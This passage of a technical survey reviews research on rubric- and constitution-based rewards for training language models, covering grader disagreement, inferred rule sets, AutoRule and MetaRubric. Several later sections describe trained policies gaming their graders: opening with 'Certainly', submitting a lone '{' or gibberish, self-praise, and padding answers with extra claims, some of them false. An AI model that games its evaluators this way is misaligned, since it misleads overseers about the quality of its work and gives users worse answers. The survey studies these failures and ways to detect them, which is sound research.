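He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) illustrate both sides of the argument in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby, apparently unaware that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their safety, but later released them because continued confinement might do more harm than good. A list of specific rules for lifts would probably not have mentioned a lockdown. The broad law still applied, but its requirements depended on whether confinement counted as harm, and GPT-4 changed its answer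 during the conversation.

To measure disagreement between graders, He and colleagues rewrote 56 principles from the constitution of Anthropic's model Claude as requirements. They then asked five open models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the 56 requirements, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The figure was over 85% for two requirements, one of which required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

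For comparison, five judges who tossed coins would disagree in 94% of conversations, since only 2 of the 32 possible outcomes are unanimous. Five independent judges who each said "complies" 90% of the time would disagree in 41%. A disagreement rate above 85% is closer to coin tossing than to consensus. But a single model that consistently interprets a requirement differently from the others could also produce that rate, even if the other four always agree.

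Constitutional AI also differs in that its grader chooses the better of two responses, whereas these models judged whether a single response met a requirement. Deciding whether an answer about spreadsheets shows a desire for humanity's benefit is hard, but deciding which of two answers shows it more may be easier. Disagreement over real training labels could therefore be lower.

He and colleagues then told the models how to interpret the requirements, using 12 strategies adapted from legal interpretation. One strategy was to stick closely to the wording, and another was to follow the rule's purpose. They measured disagreement by the entropy of the verdicts:

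$$H = -\sum_{y} P(y) \log_2 P(y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is the share of models that gave verdict $y$. A unanimous panel has an entropy of 0, a 4–1 split 0.72 and a 3–2 split 0.97. On the five most disputed requirements, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, without a strategy to follow. Some requirements benefited from almost any strategy and others from only a few. The researchers also had a model rewrite ambiguous rules until simulated readers with different strategies agreed more often.

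Both remedies make graders more consistent, which is useful in a reward, but graders can agree on the wrong interpretation. If all five models interpreted "harm" as only physical injury, the entropy would be zero and the reward would not account for damage to someone's reputation.

Principles can also conflict. Asking for the most helpful response often conflicts with asking for the safest one, and reducing long-term risks to humanity can conflict with respecting privacy. He et al. discuss such conflicts but tested each requirement separately, so their results don't show how graders would resolve a conflict between them.

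A reward also hides the fact that one meaning was chosen over others. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a judge who asked language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", which has several plausible meanings. The paper objects that such an answer can favour one meaning while looking like a statement of fact. A training label reveals even less, because it contains no explanation.

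*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that Constitutional AI gives developers no good way to predict how a model will apply a principle in a new situation. It recommends adding human decisions on example cases from different contexts and cultures. OpenAI's yes-or-no propositions already depend on worked examples. Examples narrow the grader's choices, but someone has to write them, which brings back some of the human work that made a broad principle attractive as an alternative.

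Another option is to give the reward model the principle each time it scores a response. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained a reward model this way to rank a group of responses by how well they follow a given principle. They also built a benchmark with 50 principles and found that existing reward models adapted poorly to new ones. To set the correct rankings, they combined the judgements of four language models, kept only orderings that enough of the four supported, and had two people check each one. This makes the rankings more reliable but tends to exclude cases where a principle has several reasonable interpretations, so a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence of how well a reward model handles vague principles.

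### Inferring a constitution from choices

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with a set of choices and look for a short constitution that lets a language model reproduce them:

$$\arg\max_{c} \; \mathrm{agreement}\left(p_o, \, p_M(c)\right) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original choices, $p_M(c)$ for the choices that model $M$ makes when it follows constitution $c$, and $n$ for the maximum number of principles. Their algorithm has five steps:

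1. A language model sees a pair of responses and the choice between them, and proposes several principles that would explain it. The algorithm repeats this for every pair.
2. A clustering program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The algorithm keeps one randomly chosen principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs. For each pair, it decides which response the principle favours or marks the principle as irrelevant.
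5. The algorithm drops principles that are wrong more often than right, or relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions and keeps the top $n$.

A language model already agrees with most ordinary human preferences, so a constitution can improve its predictions only a little. For a harder test, Findeis and colleagues reversed the choices in AlpacaEval, a collection of human-annotated comparisons. They inferred constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices by default and with 66% when it followed a constitution. With all 648 pairs, split evenly between inference and testing, it agreed with 34% by default and 61% with a constitution.

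GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same constitutions, did no better than chance on the reversed choices. How well an inferred rule set works therefore depends on the model that applies it, as it does with a broad principle. Removing the tests in steps 4 and 5 hurt performance more than any other change, evidently because many principles that seem to explain one choice well fail to predict others.

### AutoRule

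Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, used inferred rules directly as a reward. They gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and told it which response in each pair had won. For each pair, the model reasoned about why the winner might be better, then extracted rule-like statements from its reasoning. It merged the statements from all 256 pairs into 25 rules, such as keeping to the format the user specified and checking answers against the context provided.

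During training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct acts as the grader and gives a yes-or-no verdict on each rule. A rule that doesn't apply to the prompt counts as satisfied. The reward adds the share of satisfied rules to the score $r_\theta$ from a preference reward model:

$$R = 10 \cdot \frac{1}{25}\sum_{k=1}^{25} s_k - 7.5 + r_\theta$$

Each $s_k$ is 0 or 1, so every additional rule adds 0.4. Training also includes the usual penalty for drift. Subtracting 7.5 has no effect on GRPO's advantages, but multiplying by 10 can change which response scores higher. Wang and Xiong sampled two responses per prompt, so GRPO gives the higher-scoring one an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the gap. If one response satisfies three more rules but scores 0.5 lower on the preference reward model, its total reward is 0.7 higher with the multiplier and would be 0.38 lower without it.

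The evaluation measured how often the trained Llama-3-8B model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the evaluator's preference for longer answers.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Ordinary win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| Preference reward model only | 15.1 | 16.1 |
| Same, with settings tuned to limit length | 16.8 | 16.8 |
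| Same, with a length penalty | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| AutoRule | 21.6 | 18.6 |
| AutoRule without conciseness condition | 16.5 | 21.6 |
| AutoRule without conciseness condition or multiplier | 14.5 | 17.8 |

The paper's headline result is a 28.6% relative gain in length-controlled win rate, from 16.8% for GRPO with the same preference reward model and settings tuned to limit length to 21.6% for AutoRule. Gains elsewhere were smaller. On UltraFeedback test prompts, AutoRule's win rate against the starting model was 77.2%, compared with 76.1% for the best baseline.

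The last two rows of the table suggest that the inferred rules do not account for the headline gain on their own. In the full version, the grader says yes only if the response satisfies the rule and is also concise. Wang and Xiong wrote that condition themselves and applied it to all 25 rules. Without it, the length-controlled win rate was no better than the best baseline's, but with the multiplier still in place the ordinary win rate rose to 21.6%. That pattern would make sense if the inferred rules partly rewarded longer answers. (The paper's text describes the version in the second-to-last row as lacking only the multiplier, but the results table and the list of training runs both identify the conciseness condition as the missing part.)

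The preference data only weakly supports conciseness. On pairs where a rule favoured one response, the two inferred rules about brevity each agreed with the dataset's choice only 67% of the time, the lowest rate among the 25 rules. A rule favouring comprehensive detail agreed 79% of the time. When Wang and Xiong asked the grader the same questions 100 times with random sampling, about one answer in six differed from the most common one. They turned off random sampling in training to avoid this variation.

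The AutoRule paper tests for reward hacking by training AutoRule and three baselines for two passes over the data instead of one. On UltraFeedback, win rates for ordinary GRPO and for GRPO with a length penalty began to fall after step 52. Win rates stayed high for AutoRule and for the baseline tuned to limit length, but AutoRule did not use that baseline's stronger penalty for drift or lower learning rate. On AlpacaEval 2.0, AutoRule finished about five points ahead of the length-tuned baseline.

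The evidence is encouraging but limited. Each measurement used only 128 examples, so a win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. AutoRule also kept the preference reward model alongside the rules, so the test suggests that adding rules can delay overoptimisation of such a model, but not that inferred rules could safely replace it.

### Checking rules against the original choices

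AutoRule merges its candidate rules without first testing whether they predict the choices they came from. Xie and colleagues add such a test in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*. A language model proposes criteria for one pair of responses, and a judge uses them to choose between the two. If the judge picks the wrong one, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The method settled on a stable set of criteria after 70 pairs.

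The method then selects a small, varied subset. It represents each criterion as a vector, so that similar criteria have similar vectors, and maximises a quantity called the coding rate:

$$C = \frac{1}{2} \log \det\left( I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|} E^{\top} E \right)$$

The columns of $E$ are the vectors, $|R|$ is the number of criteria and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. With vectors of length 1 and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.5$, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.55. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the rate at 0.55, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 0.69. Selection stops when another criterion would add too little to the rate.

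With the resulting rubric, Qwen3-8B chose correctly on 80.91% of RewardBench2, a test of preference judgements. A specialised reward model trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.20%. Xie and colleagues conclude that preferences are highly compressible. However, Qwen3-8B already scored about 74% without the rubric, which added only 6.54 points, so most of its ability to judge came from its earlier training rather than from the 70 pairs.

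The method's check is also less independent than it looks, because the model that writes the criteria has already seen which response won. Its criteria could describe an incidental feature of that response and still pass. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which extends the approach to image generation, calls the check a "weak safeguard".

In Rubric-ARM, the method from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a rubric after seeing only the prompt, so it can't tailor the criteria to the winning response. A second model, the judge, uses the rubric to choose between two responses. Both models get a reward of 1 when the choice matches the preference label, and the judge gets an additional reward for addressing every criterion in the required format.

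Training both models at once would be unstable, because a change in either would alter what the other should learn. Xu and colleagues therefore train them in turn, starting with the judge, and keep the rubrics fixed while the judge learns. They report an average gain of 4.7% on reward-modelling benchmarks with both models based on Qwen3-8B.

Training a policy starts with a baseline response, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, and several sampled responses. The judge compares each sampled response with the baseline twice, swapping the order the second time. The sampled response gets half a point for each win. A judge that always picked the response shown first would give every sampled response 0.5, so its bias would favour none of them.

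The shared reward depends on whether the final choice is right, not on whether it follows from the rubric. If longer responses usually won in the training data, the model that writes rubrics could include thoroughness as a criterion, and the judge could learn to pick the longer response. Both would receive high rewards, although a person who read the rubric would expect the judge to assess content. Xu and colleagues require an explanation for each criterion, which may make this less likely, but the format reward doesn't depend on whether the explanations are true.

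### Different rules that predict the same choices

All these methods favour rules that would explain existing choices. A rule can do that even if the annotators never used it. Suppose a dataset contains these three comparisons:

| Question | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| How to repot a plant | 180 words, 4 steps covered | 90 words, 2 steps covered |
| How to renew a passport | 260 words, 5 steps covered | 150 words, 3 steps covered |
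| How to fix a puncture | 210 words, 6 steps covered | 120 words, 4 steps covered |

"Prefer the longer response" and "prefer the more complete response" both predict all three choices. Suppose a policy then writes two answers to a new question. One covers all four necessary steps in 100 words, and the other covers only three in 240 words and repeats itself. The rules rank these answers in opposite order, and the past choices don't show which ranking is right. Inverse Constitutional AI would give both rules the same score in step 4. If the clustering program had put them in the same group, a random draw would already have determined which one was kept.

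More data helps distinguish between rules only if it includes pairs on which they disagree. Suppose length and completeness favour different responses in 10% of pairs. A sample of 70 pairs then contains about seven such cases. If annotators choose the more complete response in 70% of such cases, the length rule still has about a one in eight chance of predicting more of the seven correctly. Testing the rules on new pairs from the same source doesn't solve the problem, since length and completeness usually favour the same response there too.

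A rule inferred from very few choices can fit them by luck. Findeis and colleagues inferred a personal constitution for one user from only nine choices and had no separate data to test it on. A rule unrelated to that user's preferences would have a 1 in 512 chance of predicting all nine. If a search tried 400 such rules with independent predictions, the chance that at least one would fit perfectly is 54%.

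Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't show what caused the annotators' choices, and that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. They warn that someone could pick whichever explanation makes a demographic group look bad. A developer can gather better evidence by creating pairs for which the rules predict different choices, for example by padding a response without adding content, and asking the annotators to choose again.

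DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in AutoRule doesn't settle the question either, because the model is explaining a choice it didn't make, after being told which response was preferred. The preferences in UltraFeedback usually come from GPT-4's scores, so AutoRule's 25 rules are largely DeepSeek-R1's account of what GPT-4 preferred.

A rule that predicts annotators' choices can be useful even if it isn't the reason for them. It can label similar pairs cheaply, and it can reveal a bias. Findeis and colleagues tested principles that might reflect biases on about 13,000 comparisons from three datasets. A principle that favoured "overly lengthy" responses applied to nearly all pairs in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, two large collections of human preferences, and predicted 57% and 58% of those choices respectively. A principle that favoured numbered lists applied to fewer pairs but predicted 62–73% of those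 choices across the three datasets. A rule that is right 57% of the time barely helps to predict a single choice, but a reward that includes the rule applies it to every response.

Inferred rules depend on the quality of the preference labels, just as a preference reward model does. Yu and colleagues point out that most preference datasets record which response won but not why, so a model trained on them can learn to favour length over accuracy. With written rules, a developer can at least see such a bias and delete the rule. But if the developer deletes "prefer the longer response" and keeps "prefer the more complete response", the reward will still favour longer answers if the grader judges completeness partly by length.

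## When training exploits errors in the grader

A grader that wrongly accepts one response in a hundred looks reliable when tested on a fixed set of responses. During training, the same grader can end up wrong most of the time, because reinforcement learning makes the model produce more of the responses that the grader wrongly accepts.

### How a rare error spreads

Suppose a grader accepts any answer that opens with "Certainly", and an untrained policy opens 1% of its responses that way. With 16 responses per prompt, about 15% of groups contain at least one such response. If the prompt is too hard for the policy and the other 15 responses score 0, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The GRPO advantage of the wrongly accepted response is then

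$$\frac{1 - 0.0625}{0.242} \approx 3.87$$

If eight of the 16 responses opened with the word, each of those eight would get an advantage of only 1. The update therefore reinforces an error most strongly while it is rare. The effect is weaker on easier prompts. If eight of the other responses were correct, the wrongly accepted one would get an advantage of 0.88.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors like this in an otherwise perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word and kept its arithmetic mostly correct. Its accuracy levelled off early because once every response in a group contains the word, they all score 1 and GRPO gets no learning signal. When the trigger was "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code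 and make up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

The checker's error rate before training did not predict how training turned out. One version accepted answers close to the right one, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave. Errors that fell mostly on one side of the correct answer could make training collapse, while a symmetric version with a higher error rate only made it level off. The damage depended on how often the untrained policy produced the trigger for the checker's error and how much that trigger raised its reward. A trigger that worked only half the time did not become more common during training.

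Graders with no planted errors can fail the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to accept the opening words of a reasoned answer on their own. After a policy was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

### A weak grader and a strong one

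Errors in rubric grading are usually subtler. Mahmoud and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, two on medical prompts and two on scientific ones. In each subject, one copy trained against a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other against a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, each copy answered 300 test prompts. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same responses.

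To measure how much of the policy's progress came from grading errors, the researchers defined an exploitation rate:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k} \, N_{i,k} \, J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k} \, N_{i,k}}$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. $N_{i,k}$ is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and $J_{i,k}$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Suppose the grader newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel members reject only the one with weight 5. The exploitation rate is then 5/10, or 50%. If at least one panel member had accepted that criterion, the rate would be zero.

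Under the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% in medicine under the weak grader and rose by about 25 points.

The starting rate of 39% is a share of the credits the grader gave, while the 10.3% it wrongly credited in the earlier accuracy test was a share of all medical criteria. The untrained policy met only about a quarter of its rubrics by the panel's standard. When so few credits are deserved, wrongly crediting a tenth of all criteria makes roughly a third of the credits wrong.

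The policy trained with the weak grader improved at first. In medicine, its reward from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316.

The exploitation rate could also rise because the policy has fewer criteria left that it can genuinely meet, so grader errors make up a larger share of new credits. This would be less worrying, and it probably explains part of the increase, but it doesn't explain the fall in HealthBench scores. Each combination of grader and subject had only one training run, so the exact percentages could differ in a repeat.

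The panel members are language models, so their rejections can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts each in medicine and science. Panel members had macro-F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.81, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader, scored 0.80 in both, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected under that grader may therefore have been deserved.

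Requiring all three models to agree protects against one model's mistake, but not against a mistake they share. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges carry only about two independent votes' worth of information. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes that a reference judge's errors may also change as the policy changes. The comparison with experts can't rule this out because it used responses from older GPT-4 models, not from the trained policies.

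### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each case, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into types. One of these criteria requires a response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The invented responses below show how a grader could wrongly credit that criterion through each type of error.

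| Type of error | Share of cases (%) | Response that gets credit | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0 | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass." | Doesn't mention dilution |
| Implied content counted as stated | 34.6 | "Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy and is often normal." | Leaves the reader to infer the cause |
| Loose topical matching | 29.4 | "Pregnancy causes major changes in the blood." | Matches the topic but not the claim |

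The grader's instructions said to accept a criterion only if the response met every part of it, but GPT-4o-mini often applied a looser rule, closer to "the response covers this subject". In 32.9% of all cases, the response met one required condition but missed another. Splitting such criteria in two would prevent that mistake but require more verdicts and new weights.

The weak grader gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policies seem to have produced more responses that triggered the same kinds of error, without finding new ones. A developer could check a sample of credits early in training to learn which errors are likely to become more common. However, the errors were sorted using GPT-5.4's explanations of why the grader failed, and GPT-5.4 was also on the panel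 that rejected the credits.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running a panel at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which needs only the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes ten responses to each test prompt with the rubric $C$ included in its instructions. The researchers then compare how probable the policy finds each response $y$ without the rubric and with it:

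$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, C)\Big]$$

Dividing by the length $|y|$ gives a value per token. If a response's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. A gap closer to zero means the policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it saw the rubric.

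This is a useful target because policies follow a rubric well when they can read it. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained policy 0.75 when the policy's instructions included the rubric. The policy trained against the weak grader never scored above 0.38 without the rubric in its instructions. The gap should move towards zero as a policy learns what the rubric requires, but not necessarily as it learns to exploit the grader.

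In all four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak grader, the gap stopped closing or widened again midway through training. The training reward was not a similar warning sign, because it peaked at or near the final checkpoint in every run.

However, the benefit of stopping on time was small. Across policies of three sizes trained on medical prompts with the weak grader, stopping where the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale, while choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. Developers can use the signal to decide when to stop, but not to identify which verdicts are wrong.

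### Why accuracy on fixed responses is a poor guide

Huang and colleagues found that choosing a grader by its accuracy on a fixed set of responses, as developers often do, can lead to the wrong choice. Their hybrid check used a program to grade answers and a model to review the ones the program rejected. They first used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general reasoning model, as the reviewer, then fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's.

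They also tried two published verifiers, general-verifier and xVerify-3B-Ia. The first reasons in writing before giving a verdict, as both versions of the DeepSeek model do, while the second gives its verdict directly. The table shows each model's accuracy on answers the program had rejected, and how often two simple attacks fooled it. One attack submits an empty symbol, such as a single "{", as the answer. The other adds a prefix asserting that the answer is correct.

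| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Fooled by empty symbols (%) | Fooled by prefixes (%) | Hacking during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6 | 21.7 | No |
| Fine-tuned version | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5 | 35.0 | Yes |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 5.9 | 22.1 | No |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |

Fine-tuning improved the checking model's precision and recall, but training a policy against the fine-tuned model failed. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores for the policy's responses and its accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell sharply. The policy had learned to submit a single "{" or a long string of gibberish. The policy's best checkpoint averaged 55.6 across six benchmarks, compared with 57.3 when the original model was the checker and 55.0 with the program alone. On general science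 questions, the policy began hacking the checker after about 200 steps and scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below its 36.4% before training.

With xVerify-3B-Ia, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 21.7% in the final steps, with no late collapse.

The fixed test did not reveal the weakness because it contained genuine attempts at mathematics problems. If no answer in the test is a lone "{", a verifier's willingness to accept "{" does not lower its measured accuracy. During training, the policy can submit anything, and updates reinforce whatever scores well.

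Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons why direct verdicts were more robust. A deceptive answer can influence more text when the verifier writes out its reasoning, and training on a choice between right and wrong may teach a model to ignore superficial features. Both are plausible, but xVerify-3B-Ia also differed from the others in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direct verdicts.

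Attack tests don't fully predict what happens in training. The original reasoning model accepted empty symbols almost as often as the fine-tuned version, yet the policy did not exploit this weakness. Prefixes often fooled general-verifier, but a policy trained with it on the harder Skywork-OR1 dataset averaged 60.6, compared with 58.7 for a policy trained with the program alone. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find the original model's flaws. If so, a verifier may become unsafe when it is used to train a stronger policy.

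A larger grader isn't necessarily safer. Gupta and Joshi report that, in tests, single symbols and generic openings to a reasoned answer fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% of the time. The rates were 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1.

### Graders with a deliberate bias

An ordinary grader may have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* addresses this with CHERRL, a test environment in which researchers add one known bias to the reward:

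$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

$J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score from Qwen3.5-27B. A second copy of that model checks the policy's response for one habit, such as praising its own answer, and sets $b$ to 1 if it detects the habit. Since the two parts are separate, the researchers can see when the policy starts to earn the bonus at the expense of the clean score.

They trained Qwen3-4B with four biases on each of two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. To explain the timing, they calculated an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, which compares how common the habit rewarded by the bias was among successful and unsuccessful responses. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both.

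| Dataset | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Closing phrases such as "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Warm, reassuring closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions | The word "empower" and its relatives | 1.09 | 116 |

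The policy tended to exploit a habit sooner when that habit was already common in good responses. A likely reason is that rewarding good responses also reinforces the habits they contain. The evidence comes from only six runs, but the pattern held when the researchers repeated representative runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

After that, how quickly a habit spread depended partly on how easily the policy could produce it. The rewarded format spread the slowest. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced it in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other habits.

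The self-praising policy trained on health questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for a policy trained without the bias. Such damage could go undetected on a more general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, the self-praising policy trained on instructions scored 10.5 and its unbiased counterpart scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard evaluator rewarded some of the same habits.

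CHERRL's biases are stronger and more consistent than most real ones, because a response gets a large bonus whenever the second judge finds the favoured habit. A real grader might favour self-praise only slightly or only on some prompts, which could delay or prevent reward hacking.

The researchers also built an agent that looks for hacking in the training logs without access to the clean score. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and searches for the step where the change began. It detected the hacking in all six runs and, with its better underlying model, placed the start an average of 20 steps from the reference point. A simpler monitor that judged checkpoints separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't show the agent's false alarm rate. The agent only reports the problem, so the developer still has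 to repair the reward.

### Credit for missing content

A grader can also credit content that isn't in the response. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) call this vacuous credit. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

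A test of this problem used 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training. GPT-5.5 edited each one to remove everything that met a particular criterion while keeping generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for that criterion in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When the edit removed generic statements instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Compared with removing generic statements, removing the required content lowered the rate of credit by only 11 points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini. Some edits may have left part of the required content in place, but that is unlikely to explain most of these results.

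A single undeserved credit can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose four responses score 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, and 0.20 of the first score is vacuous credit. The first response is above the mean of 0.525, so training reinforces it. With its correct score of 0.40, it would be below the new mean of 0.475, and training would discourage it. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench prompts with each of the two graders, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell.

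Their remedy requires the grader to give three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the available evidence supports it. The lowest score counts:

$$\text{credit} = \min(\text{satisfaction}, \text{coverage}, \text{support})$$

If the grader gives the stent response 1 for satisfaction but 0 for coverage, the response earns nothing for that criterion. An additional reward depends on whether a small model can answer factual questions using only the policy's response. Between training stages, the system rewrites ambiguous criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails.

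Across three models, the full MetaRubric method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric. It raised scores on a difficult part of HealthBench by 2.5 to 3.2 points. However, changing only the training algorithm produced much of the same improvement. With Qwen3-4B, Dr. GRPO scored 13.28 on the HealthBench questions and MetaRubric scored 13.02.

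The evidence checks account for only part of MetaRubric's advantage. Removing them lowered Qwen3-4B's score on the HealthBench questions by 1.2 points, while keeping the rubric's wording and weights fixed lowered it by 3.2. Each result comes from a single training run. The checks also depend on the grader's judgement, because the coverage and support scores are assigned by GPT-5.4-mini, the same model that kept giving credit in 69.8% of the deletion tests.

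## When training exploits what the rules leave out

Even a grader that makes no mistakes can apply only the criteria in the rubric, so the policy can still earn a higher score with a worse answer.

### Higher scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical policy they had trained with the strong grader, where the exploitation rate had stayed low. A panel of three frontier models compared the policy's responses to 500 prompts with those of the starting model, from before reinforcement learning. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

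Without the rubrics, the judges rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The average response had nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

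The judges without rubrics still had instructions, which somewhat favoured the starting model. They were told to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but judges with other instructions might have preferred the starting model less often. The instructions are a less plausible explanation for the fall in factual correctness, because the scale tied that rating to the number of false claims. The comparison relied entirely on language models, so it doesn't show what doctors would have preferred.

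The same policy did less badly on HealthBench prompts. Its HealthBench score rose by almost half during training, while its overall rating without rubrics fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench scores also come from rubrics, so a gain is weaker evidence of better answers than it appears, even though physicians wrote the criteria.

A stronger grader limited the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by about 2.3 points with the weak grader and 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.7 points with the weak grader and 0.3 points with the strong one.

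### Why adding claims raises the reward

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight. A response meets these by including something, such as three named symptoms, a particular fact or advice to see a doctor. Absence criteria, which a response meets by avoiding something such as a false statement, held 8.6%. The rest fitted neither group. One likely reason for the imbalance is that a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs but not every way an answer might go wrong.

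Suppose a rubric has ten presence criteria and one criterion against false claims, each with a weight of 1. A response that meets four presence criteria and makes no false claims scores 5/11. The policy then adds three claims, one of them false, and each meets another presence criterion. For example, the false claim might meet a requirement to discuss treatment options by discussing a treatment that doesn't work. The response now meets seven presence criteria but fails the false-claims criterion, so it scores 7/11. The reward has risen by 2/11, although the grader judged every criterion correctly.

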